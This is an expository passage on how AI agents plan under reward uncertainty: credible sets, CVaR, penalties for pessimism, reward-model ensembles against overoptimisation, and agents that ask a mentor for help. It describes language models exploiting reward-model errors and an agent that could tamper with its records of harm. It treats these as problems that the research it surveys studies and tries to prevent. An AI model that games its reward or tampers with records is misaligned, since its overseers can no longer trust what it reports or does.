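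The budget can also make a route look safer than it is when errors have a common cause. For example, the designers may want the robot to keep off all unfamiliar ground, in which case all ten kinds would be bad. If there is a 10 percent chance of this, the route has a 10 percent chance of scoring −30, but a planner with a budget of three would still compute a worst case of 5.

### Who chooses the threshold

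Designers can use the theory to set the threshold only if they already know what prior probability they have assigned to the true model. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda study an agent that imitates a human demonstrator and uses the $\alpha$ rule to decide which models of the demonstrator to consider. They prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is the true model's prior probability. They recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below $w$, but $w$ is unknown, and they write that they cannot offer general guidance on estimating it.

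If the prior treats 1,000 hypotheses as equally probable, a 99 percent guarantee requires an $\alpha$ of one in 100,000, and with a million hypotheses it requires one in 100 million. Designers who add hypotheses to cover more dangers must lower $\alpha$ to keep the same guarantee, which allows more hypotheses to block an action.

An agent can use a very low threshold without becoming too cautious if it gets plenty of informative evidence. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated an imitator of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million models of the travel agent and used an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the travel agent to choose about 487 times per run, roughly 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client quit. Each answer gave the imitator direct evidence about the behaviour it was trying to learn.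 A planner that is unsure about lava and gets no evidence about it would stay just as cautious however long it ran.

Few designers could compute such a set for a rich class of hypotheses, so they may use an ensemble of trained models instead. An ensemble of five models cannot represent a posterior probability of one in a million. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

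When designers can list the hypotheses near the threshold, they should check what would happen if each one they leave out were true. For the delivery robot, a $\beta$ of 0.98 leaves out only h4, and the robot would lose 1 point if h4 were true. A $\beta$ of 0.85 also leaves out h3, and the robot then crosses a surface that has a 2 percent chance of ruining it. The designers should decide whether that risk is acceptable, and not leave the decision to an engineer who is only trying to make the robot move more often.

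### When the true reward is left out

If the true reward hypothesis falls outside the credible set, the agent plans as though it were impossible. Further evidence may return it to the set, but only if the evidence distinguishes it from the hypotheses that remain.

Bengio and colleagues describe a case with two theories of harm. One says that harm counts when it happens, and the other says that it counts when someone records it. While the recording system works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative probabilities don't change. If the second theory starts out much more probable, a high $\alpha$ can exclude the first one indefinitely. The agent then considers no hypothesis under which tampering with the records is harmful. With a sufficiently low $\alpha$, both theories very probably stay in the agent's set of hypotheses until the recording system fails, and the agent can avoid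 tampering if the first theory treats it as a harm.

The true reward may also be missing from the class of hypotheses, in which case no threshold can include it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume that the truth is in the class, but concede that this is infeasible in many realistic settings. They think a good approximation would plausibly be enough if it also gave bad events a low probability, but they leave the proof to future research.

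## Replacing the single worst case with a softer penalty

A hypothesis just inside a credible set can rule out any action, while one just outside has no influence. Softer rules keep every hypothesis, and each one's influence depends on how probable it is and how badly the action scores under it.

### Averaging the worst few percent

One such rule is to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), as the most cautious agent in the factory example did. To find the CVaR for the worst 5 percent of the posterior, the agent ranks the hypotheses from lowest score to highest, takes them in order until their combined probability reaches 5 percent, and averages their scores.

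For the delivery robot's known road, the worst 5 percent consists of 1 percent from h4, where the score is −1, and 4 percent from the other hypotheses, where it is 4, for an average of 3.0. For the new surface, the worst 5 percent consists of 2 percent from h3, where the score is −100, and 3 percent from h2, where it is −2, for an average of −41.2.

| Worst fraction averaged | Stay | Known road | New surface | Choice |
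|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0 | −1 | −100 | Stay |
| 5 percent | 0 | 3.0 | −41.2 | Known road |
| 20 percent | 0 | 3.75 | −5.2 | Known road |
| 100 percent | 0 | 3.95 | 6.96 | New surface |

The robot takes the road for any fraction between 1.25 percent and about 50 percent. If h2 and h4 swapped probabilities, a robot using a credible set would never take the road, but one using CVaR would still take it for fractions between about 9 and 33 percent, because CVaR accounts for how little the robot loses under h4. Splitting h1 into a hundred copies doesn't affect CVaR, since each copy has the same scores as h1 and their probabilities add up to h1's.

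Brown and colleagues use a general formula that works for any posterior:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q[X] = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \sigma - X)\big]\right)$$

Here $X$ is the action's score under a hypothesis drawn from the posterior, and $q$ is the worst fraction. The best $\sigma$ is the score at the boundary of that fraction, and the second term is the average shortfall from that score across the fraction. For the road, the boundary is 4 and only h4 falls short, by 5 points, so the result is 4 − (0.01 × 5)/0.05 = 3. Averaging every score at or below the boundary would wrongly give 3.95, the ordinary mean, because all the road's scores are at or below 4.

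The boundary score itself is a common measure in finance, called value at risk. It is a poor guide to rare disasters because it ignores how bad they are. The surface's value at risk for the worst 5 percent is −2, and it would still be −2 if h3 meant a loss of a million points. Value at risk is also harder to plan with than CVaR. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Brown and colleagues turned the CVaR problem into a linear program and solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

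Drawing more hypotheses makes a maximin planner more pessimistic, but it gives a CVaR planner a more accurate estimate of the same quantity. With too few samples, however, CVaR is the same as maximin. If there are 20 equally weighted samples, the worst 5 percent is just the lowest sample. The same happens with an ensemble of five models for any fraction up to 20 percent.

The choice of zero point still matters, though less than under maximin, where the robot chose whichever option the designers had set to zero. A robot that averages the worst 5 percent takes the road if the designers measure every score relative to staying or to the road, but it crosses the surface if they measure relative to the surface.

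### Blending the tail with the mean

A planner that looks only at the tail ignores everything an action could gain in ordinary conditions. Brown and colleagues therefore combine the two:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

The function $\psi(\pi,R)$ measures how well policy $\pi$ does if $R$ is the true reward function, either in total or relative to a demonstrator. When $\lambda$ is 1, the agent maximises expected reward, and when $\lambda$ is 0, it considers only the tail.

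The delivery robot stays put if it considers only the worst 1 percent. It takes the road once the mean has a weight of about 0.20, and crosses the surface only when the weight reaches 0.97. At least in this example, the designers therefore have a wide range of settings that produce the sensible choice.

Brown and colleagues tested the blend on the grid of red and white squares described earlier. They compared it with LPAL, the worst-case method that behaved erratically on that grid, and with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a risk-neutral method whose agent sometimes crossed red squares and sometimes moved away from the exit.

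The planner that measured its reward relative to the demonstrator's became more likely to take a shortcut through red as the weight on the mean rose. Over its range of settings, it beat both older methods on expected return and on the average of the worst 5 percent.

This is weaker evidence against maximin than it looks. Much of the older methods' erratic movement comes from trying to reproduce the demonstrator's totals for each colour, which a maximin planner needn't do. Brown and colleagues also had no true reward function to test against. They scored all the policies on the same sampled hypotheses that the blended planner had optimised for, which gave it an advantage. The experiment does show that one adjustable rule can produce a range of sensible behaviour between the two extremes.

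The linear program needs a finite list of states and a known model of what each action does. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) removed both requirements in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their agent tries out its current policy, scores the resulting trajectories under every reward hypothesis, and finds the cutoff for the worst fraction of scores. It then adjusts the policy to raise the average score, giving extra weight to the hypotheses at or below the cutoff. Scoring the same trajectories under many hypotheses takes more computation but doesn't require collecting more trajectories. They found that the method did significantly better than other imitation methods when the demonstrations were few and ambiguous.

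### An adversary that pays for pessimism

Maximin is equivalent to letting an adversary choose the hypothesis after seeing the agent's plan. A softer version penalizes the adversary for departing from the posterior. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to derive a penalty for language-model training, but the argument applies to any action with an uncertain score.

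Let $r$ be the action's score and $p$ the posterior. The adversary replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ and pays $b$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(Q\,\|\,p)$, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The action's pessimistic score is

$$\min_Q\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + b\,D(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

To solve this, define a tilted distribution $Q^*$ that multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by $e^{-r/b}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The tilt gives low scores more weight. Substituting $Q^*$ into the expression turns it into

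$$b\,D(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - b\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big]$$

Only the first term depends on the adversary's choice, and its smallest value is zero, when $Q = Q^*$. The pessimistic score is therefore

$$-b\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big]$$

When $b$ is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary at the posterior, so the score is the mean. As $b$ falls towards zero, the adversary can put all its weight on the worst hypothesis, and the score falls to the minimum. Over this range of $b$, the delivery robot chooses each of its three options in turn.

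| $b$ | Stay | Known road | New surface | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.95 | 5.2 | New surface |
| 10 | 0 | 3.94 | −60.9 | Known road |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.54 | −99.6 | Stay |

The robot takes the road for any $b$ between about 0.22 and 69. The formula also shows why an improbable hypothesis is less able to block an action. An action's pessimistic score can't exceed its score under any one hypothesis plus $b\log(1/p_h)$, where $p_h$ is that hypothesis's probability. The added term is larger for less probable hypotheses. With $b = 10$, it is about 138 points for a one-in-a-million hypothesis, which therefore has little effect unless it predicts a loss of roughly that size. A trivial objection such as h4 can no longer block an action at this setting.

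A hypothesis that predicts enormous losses can still dominate the penalty, and may even make it infinite, because the exponential grows so fast. In the invented factory example, the cost of leaving the machine alone follows a gamma distribution with a scale of 10. For any $b$ of 10 or less, the pessimistic cost of doing nothing is infinite, although the CVaR, the average over the worst 1 percent, is only 42. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for distributions with heavy tails.

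### How a variance penalty goes wrong

If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the exponential penalty reduces to

$$m - \frac{s^2}{2b}$$

This is one reason engineers often subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. For other distributions it is only an approximation, which gets worse as $b$ falls.

The exact exponential score can never be lower than the score under the worst hypothesis, but its approximation, the variance rule, can be. The new surface has a mean of 6.96 and a variance of about 243. With $b = 1$, the variance rule gives it −114, although no hypothesis puts it below −100. Hahami and colleagues show the same fault in an ensemble of ten reward models, eight of which rate a suspect answer highly while two flag it. At small values of $b$, the variance rule gives the answer a lower score than either of the two models that flag it, which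 no distribution over the ten models' scores could justify.

The problem arises because the variance squares each score's deviation from the mean, so doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. The rule also penalizes outcomes above the mean as much as those below it, so it can prefer a certain harm to an uncertain good. Suppose one action loses 10 points under every hypothesis, and another gains either 1 point or 101 with equal probability. The second action has a mean of 51 and a variance of 2,500. With $b = 10$, the rule scores it at 51 − 125 = −74, so the agent chooses the certain loss. Maximin would score the second action at 1, and the exact exponential rule would score it at about 7.9.

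Subtracting the standard deviation avoids the mismatch in units but can still penalize an action for having a chance of a high reward. Suppose Alice's robot thinks a strange object is probably worth nothing but has a 1 percent chance of being a pot of gold worth 100 points. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 9.9, so the robot scores the object at −8.9 and avoids it, even though the object is worth at least 0 under every hypothesis. Designers who use either rule should at least check that an action's final score never falls below its lowest score under any hypothesis.

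Small ensembles also give a poor estimate of the variance. With five models and normally distributed scores, the typical error is about 71 percent of the variance. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, since five models give an even worse estimate of the distribution's finer shape. They also suggest setting $b$ to the number that already controls how far training may move a language model from its starting point. This avoids tuning a separate number, but they concede that the two serve different purposes and needn't be equal.

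### What ensembles did in language-model training

Researchers who train language models face the same choice of rule when they combine several reward models. The danger is overoptimisation, in which a language model's answers keep scoring higher with the reward model while their real quality stops improving or falls.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining five reward models: taking the mean, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead of people to label pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels. In some runs they reversed 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

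One of the two methods tested for using the scores was best-of-N selection, where a language model writes $N$ answers and the one with the highest reward-model score is selected. With up to 12,500 answers per question, ensembles improved the final result over a single reward model by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

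In the other test, which used reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when the researchers also added a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. In these experiments, the language model improved further with the minimum than with a single reward model, so the minimum was not overconservative.

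*Helping or Herding?* reported a less favourable result for the minimum, which did worse than the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation in ensembles of five reward models. Its researchers used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. To do this, they pretrained five versions of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times. Hahami and colleagues attribute the result to the minimum discarding every score except the lowest, which matters most when the ensemble is small or its members are alike.

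The researchers first had to deal with a version of the zero-point problem. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only which of two answers to the same question is better, and by how much. It would fit the data equally well if it added 5 points to every answer to that question. If one member of an ensemble scored a question's answers far lower than the other four did, the minimum would always be that member's score, and the other four would have no effect. The researchers prevented this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Anyone who takes the minimum of several learned rewards needs an adjustment of this kind.

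In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply the worst case directly to the language models. They divide the preference data into separate parts, train one model on each, and base each answer's probability on the lowest that any of the models gives it. In experiments with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, this improved on the standard method of training on preferences without a reward model.

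They also show that, in a simplified case with a finite list of questions and answers, the best ensemble is the smallest one that still guarantees pessimism. Their procedure can stall too. It proposes answers from one model and rejects those to which the others assign low probability, so it takes longer to reply when no answer is likely under all the models.

### When every model makes the same mistake

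A cautious ensemble can perform poorly because its rule is too cautious and rejects good answers because of disagreement among the models, or because the models all overrate the same bad answer.

A more cautious rule can make a shared error worse. Suppose five models give a good answer scores of 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12, and all give a bad answer 8. The good answer wins by 9 to 8 if the agent uses the mean, but loses by 8 to 6 if it uses the minimum and by 8 to 7 if it subtracts half the variance from the mean. Someone who saw the bad answer win might conclude that the agent needed a stronger penalty, even though the penalty caused the bad answer to win.

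The errors that ensembles failed to prevent in *Helping or Herding?* were shared errors of this kind. Language models rewarded for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those rewarded for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants gave formulaic answers. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, so their test results did not show how they would differ on new answers. On two of the tasks, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

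Separate training data, as in Barla and colleagues' method, should make some errors less alike, though not those that come from shared pretraining.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, examined where the reward model's errors arise. They classed an answer as unsupported if it contained a word or word fragment that, judging by the reward model's training data, had effectively no chance of appearing at that point. The reward model agreed with a larger model standing in for humans on 75.9 percent of comparisons without unsupported answers, but on only 58.1 percent of comparisons with them, which is not far above chance. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on.

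In the same experiments, policies trained against ensembles of four reward models still overoptimised, whether the ensembles used the minimum or a variance penalty. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the members all overrating the same unfamiliar answers. They add that a general penalty distorts the scores of familiar answers, which the reward model can score quite accurately. An ensemble can therefore penalise familiar answers too much and unfamiliar ones too little.

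Their own method gives the lowest possible value to any unsupported step and leaves the values of supported steps alone. It achieved the highest scores from the larger model at all three reward model sizes they tested. But it still applies a strict worst-case rule to anything new, so it would reject an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it would reject unfamiliar lava. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, which can usually express a good answer in familiar words, but a robot in unfamiliar surroundings may have no familiar option.

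### Penalising answers that look unfamiliar

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply a softer penalty for unfamiliarity to best-of-N selection. Their method needs only one reward model, so it doesn't depend on disagreement within an ensemble. They train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. This network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it trained on, so they subtract a multiple of its error from each answer's reward.

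The test used a 3-billion-parameter language model, which wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The second network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so the harder problems in MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard were new to it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $N$ and at $N = 512$.

| Test | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
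|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

When answers were picked by reward alone, choosing from more of them eventually gave worse results on all three tests. The penalty greatly reduced this decline on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, and slightly reduced it on MATH-500. But on the two harder tests, the best rule was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar-looking answer. A reward model that does more harm than good needs to be replaced, since adjusting the penalty will not fix it.

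On GSM8K, where the reward model was useful, Yu and colleagues also varied the share of the final score that came from the penalty. With 512 answers, accuracy rose from 71.2 percent with no penalty to 76.0 percent at a share of 0.4 and 81.0 percent at 0.8, then fell to 79.8 percent when the penalty was the whole score. Too much caution therefore reduced accuracy far less than too little. The kind of uncertainty also mattered. When the second network predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activity, accuracy with 512 answers never exceeded 74.9 percent.

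Yu and colleagues consider an earlier approach, which keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the language model's usual output, too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their own penalty is more selective, but it also favours conventional answers. In one of their examples, it moved a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format from first place out of 1,000 to 996th. In another, it moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. The penalty suits school maths because correct solutions tend to look alike, but a correct and original solution might rank lower.

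### Doing without the penalty

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) question whether agents need a penalty at all. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour before deployment. Most methods penalise actions missing from the record. Ni and colleagues instead train an agent to maximise its expected reward over many possible models of the world, and give it a memory so that it can adjust to what it observes.

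The simplest example is a choice between two slot machines. The agent has data on only the first, which pays out half the time, and it will play 100 times. With a strong enough penalty for uncertainty, it plays the first machine every time. Without the penalty, it tries the second machine for a while and then sticks with whichever seems better.

Suppose the agent tries the second machine ten times and then makes the right choice. If the second machine pays out 10 percent of the time, the agent wins 46 times on average, compared with 50 if it had never experimented. If the second machine pays out 90 percent of the time, the agent wins 90 times on average. It risks losing 4 wins for the chance of gaining 40. This agent differs from the simple expected-reward planner that crossed the unfamiliar surface because it values actions partly for the information they provide.

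Ni and colleagues tested the approach on 33 sets of recorded data, mostly from simulated robots. It set new records on 7 of them, though only 3 of the gains were statistically significant. Its average score was fairly close to that of the best cautious method on one group of walking and running tasks (80.1 against 83.6), but well below it on a group of maze tasks (28.8 against 64.9).

The agent's results depended heavily on the quality of the record. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 sets of mostly poor behaviour, and on 5 of the 7 sets of fairly good behaviour with moderate variety. On the 15 sets of fairly good but narrow behaviour, it was among the best on only 3. As with the slot machines, an agent has much more to gain from departing from the record when the recorded behaviour is bad than when it is already good.

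Adding a penalty back to the same agent helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On the walking and running tasks, the average score barely changed with a small penalty but fell from 80.1 to 57.4 with the largest. On one hopping task, a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty size varied by task, so a single setting would have been too cautious for some and not cautious enough for others.

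The usual penalty keeps agents from overestimating actions they have never tried, so removing it required other safeguards. Ni and colleagues replaced it with long simulated runs, often of 64 to 512 steps, so that the agent relied more on predicted rewards and less on its own estimate of what would follow. They used 100 world models and ended a run whenever the models disagreed more than they did anywhere in the recorded data. This cut-off is also a form of caution, but it limits the simulated runs rather than lowering an action's score. When the researchers made it much stricter, the runs became too short and the average score on the walking and running tasks fell to 22.5.

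The researchers also tuned two settings for each data set by checking the agent's performance in the real test environment, a common practice in this field. Designers can't tune an agent this way if they worry that its first attempt in that environment could be disastrous.

The case for dropping the penalty therefore holds only if the agent can adapt after deployment, can recover from its mistakes, and has world models good enough for long simulations. An agent that plays a bad slot machine ten times gives up only a few wins, but a delivery robot ruined on its first trip across the new surface can't make up the loss on later trips. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest putting the penalty back where safety is critical.

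A further obstacle is that an agent unsure what its designers want, such as the delivery robot, never observes the true reward, whereas the slot-machine player sees whether it has won. Trying things out helps such an agent only if someone tells it afterwards how they felt about the result.

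## Asking a person when no action looks safe

An agent that can ask a person before it acts can find out what its designers want without first risking an unsafe action. The designers have to decide when it should ask, what it should ask and how far it should trust the answer. They can't leave these decisions to the worst-case criterion, because a strict worst-case planner may never ask.

### When to hand over control

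Cohen and Hutter's agent decides at every step whether to let its mentor choose the action. As well as a posterior over world models, it has a posterior over mentor models, which are guesses about the mentor's policy. The agent draws one model of each kind at random and calculates $X$, the long-run reward the mentor would earn if both models were correct. It compares this with its own pessimistic value $Y$, the highest worst-case value that any policy has over the credible set. It defers to the mentor if

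$$X > Y + Z \quad \text{or} \quad Y = 0$$

Here $Z$ is random positive noise, such as a number between 0 and 2 with all values equally likely. $Y = 0$ is the zero condition described earlier, in which the agent can't guarantee itself any reward.

If $X$ is 0.8 and $Y$ is 0.5, the agent defers when the noise is below the difference, 0.3, which happens 15 percent of the time. A larger difference makes deferring more likely. But all the values lie between 0 and 1, so the difference can't exceed 1, and with this noise the agent defers at most half the time unless the zero condition holds.

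The agent is pessimistic about its own plans but not about the mentor's. A world model with a 5 percent probability supplies the estimate $X$ on about one step in 20, even if more probable models predict a lower reward. The agent therefore weighs each chance that the mentor could do better by its probability.

A paralysed agent may still take a long time to ask. The delivery robot can always score 0 by staying, and its lowest possible score is −100, so the zero condition doesn't hold. If we rescale its scores so that −100 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, staying is worth 0.909 and the road is worth 0.945 unless h4 is true. If the robot is certain that its mentor would take the road, the gap is 0.036, and the robot asks on about 1.8 percent of steps, or once in every 55. The gap is small because the possible loss of 100 points widens the scale, so a gain of 4 points becomes only 0.036. Designers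 can shorten the wait by choosing noise that is usually close to zero, which Cohen and Hutter's conditions allow.

### What the mentor makes possible

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, this agent's own policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. Both results assume that the agent considers the true world model and the mentor's true policy possible.

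Roughly, the argument is that the agent occasionally defers to the mentor as long as some plausible pair of models predicts a value higher than the agent's pessimistic value. Each time, it sees what the mentor does and what happens next. The models in the credible set therefore become accurate about the results of copying the mentor, and the worst-case value of copying the mentor approaches its true value. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, it can't keep doing worse than the mentor would. The agent stops asking once no plausible pair of models predicts a gain.

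Neither result shows how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite-time performance bounds for agents in environments this general, apart from bounds on prediction errors. The usual kind of bound is impossible because an environment may contain traps from which the agent can't recover. The agent also couldn't be run with a rich class of models, because computing the posterior would take too long. Cohen and Hutter hope the agent will inspire practical approximations.

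### Learning when mistakes are permanent

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such traps with the Heaven or Hell problem. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. It can't go back after trying one, so trial and error can't guarantee a good result, but a single question to a mentor who knows the answer can.

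Many performance guarantees don't account for this kind of mistake. They are based on comparing the agent with other policies that start from its current state, so an agent in Hell counts as successful because no policy could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues include Cohen and Hutter's result among these guarantees. Cohen and Hutter's agent therefore relies on their separate guarantee about unprecedented events to stay out of Hell.

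Plaut and colleagues use a stricter measure. They start the agent and the mentor in the same place, let each run for $T$ steps, and define regret as the difference between their total rewards. To keep regret low without asking at every step, the agent has to apply what it learns in one state to similar states. They assume that this is possible within limits:

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

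Here $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in state $s$, and $\mu$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The left side is how much that chance changes if the agent, in state $s$, takes the mentor's action from state $s'$ instead of the mentor's action from $s$. Under the assumption, this change is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two states. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption would fail unless the two spots were far apart in the agent's representation of them.

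At each step, the agent predicts what the mentor would do. It then looks for a similar state in which it has already asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise it asks, follows the mentor, and stores the answer. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than $T$, so the agent asks on a shrinking share of steps while its average regret approaches zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both grow in proportion to

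$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions the agent needs to describe a state. With many dimensions, this is hardly slower than $T$ itself. The table shows what the formula gives for a run of a million steps, again ignoring constants.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

An agent in one dimension needs about 100 million steps to bring the share down to 1 percent, and an agent in ten dimensions needs about $10^{44}$. The agent has to ask about every region of the state space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

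Their agent learns only from the mentor's answers, not from observed rewards. This setting suits an agent that is unsure what its designers want, such as the delivery robot, better than Cohen and Hutter's does. But it also means the agent learns to match its mentor, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent can use observed rewards to do better.

The method needs an exact measure of how similar two states are, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that some such restriction is necessary. Without one, any agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly avoid it.

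### Finding a safe plan with few questions

An agent that plans for itself, rather than asking a mentor what to do, has to choose what to ask about. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch. To reach it, the robot must dirty a carpet, move a box or open a door. The human has told the robot that it may change some things and must not change others, but has not mentioned the rest. The robot treats anything unmentioned as forbidden until it has asked.

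Under that rule alone, staying put would always count as safe. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by also requiring a safe policy to reach the goal. The robot asks questions until it either finds a permitted route or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the human that it can't do the job safely.

The robot tries to prove either that some route is permitted or that none is, using the fewest questions on average. It first lists the routes that would be best under some possible combination of answers, and it only needs to ask about items that at least one of these routes would change. If it finds a forbidden item on every route, it has proved that none is permitted. To prove that some route is permitted, it uses blocking sets. A blocking set is a minimal group of items that would close every route if all of them were forbidden. Once the robot has found a permitted item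 in every blocking set, it knows that a permitted route exists.

One of the paper's methods scores each item $\phi$ by its expected progress towards both endings:

$$p_F\,\frac{\text{remaining blocking sets with }\phi}{\text{remaining blocking sets}} \;+\; (1-p_F)\,\frac{\text{remaining routes with }\phi}{\text{remaining routes}}$$

Here $p_F$ is the probability that the human permits the robot to change $\phi$. In the paper's example, one of the robot's two routes changes items A and B, and the other changes A and C. The human permits A with probability 0.5, and B and C with probability 0.6 each. The blocking sets are A alone, and B together with C. The formula gives A a score of 0.75 and B and C 0.5 each, so the robot asks about A first. If the human forbids A, no route is left, so the robot needs only one question. On average, the robot asks 1.7 questions. If it began with the item most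 likely to be permitted, it would ask 2.24.

The method can ask too many questions when a safe route probably doesn't exist. If the probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for the others, it still starts with A and asks 2.71 questions on average. A slower method, which estimates the probability of each ending, starts with B and asks 2.09 on average.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on small grids with up to 14 randomly placed carpets that the robot might or might not be allowed to dirty. Both methods came close to the smallest possible average number of questions. With 14 carpets, computing the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either method took.

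These results assume that the human answers correctly, that each answer gives no information about the others, and that nothing changes while the robot is asking. The robot must also have a list of everything its actions could change. Alice's robot, for example, cannot ask about lava if it has no way to represent lava.

Under this approach, the delivery robot would ask, "May I use the road?" The designers would say yes unless h4 is true, so one question would almost always be enough.

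### Why the most informative question may not help

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be key to making their robot less cautious. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose such questions. Its agent repeatedly offers Alice a small set of reward functions and asks which is best, instead of asking her to write one.

In one example, Alice wants an agent to buy flights. She adjusts its reward function until it picks the right flight in training, a daytime flight with no stops for \$7. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the agent never wrongly picked one. The agent then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would lead it to buy an overnight flight for \$6 and another that would lead it to buy a daytime flight for \$8. Neither is the flight she wants most, but the agent learns from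 her choice of the \$8 flight that she dislikes flying overnight.

The agent selects the question with the highest expected information gain about the true reward function $r^*$. If $w$ is Alice's answer, the gain is

$$\mathcal{H}[w] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[\mathcal{H}[w \mid r^*]\big]$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures unpredictability. The first term is larger for questions whose answers the agent can't predict, and the second subtracts any unpredictability that comes from mistakes Alice might make.

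Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on flight shopping and a navigation task. After as few as five answers to small questions, the inferred rewards generalised better than those from ordinary inverse reward design, even when the agent chose the questions at random. Choosing questions for information gain improved results further. However, their agents planned for the average reward function, so a single improbable hypothesis could not stop them from acting.

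The most informative question can be the wrong one for a worst-case planner to ask. Suppose the delivery robot can ask about one hazard at a time, whether h2, h3 or h4 is true, and always gets a correct answer. The information gain of a question is then the entropy of its answer, which is highest for the hazard whose probability is closest to one half. The table also shows how much each answer would raise the expected score of a planner that maximises expected reward, and what the worst-case planner would do after each answer.

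| Question | Information gain | Rise in expected score | Worst-case choice after yes | Worst-case choice after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is h2 true? | 0.37 bits | 0.42 | Known road | Stay |
| Is h3 true? | 0.14 bits | 2.08 | Known road | Stay |
| Is h4 true? | 0.08 bits | 0 | New surface | Known road |

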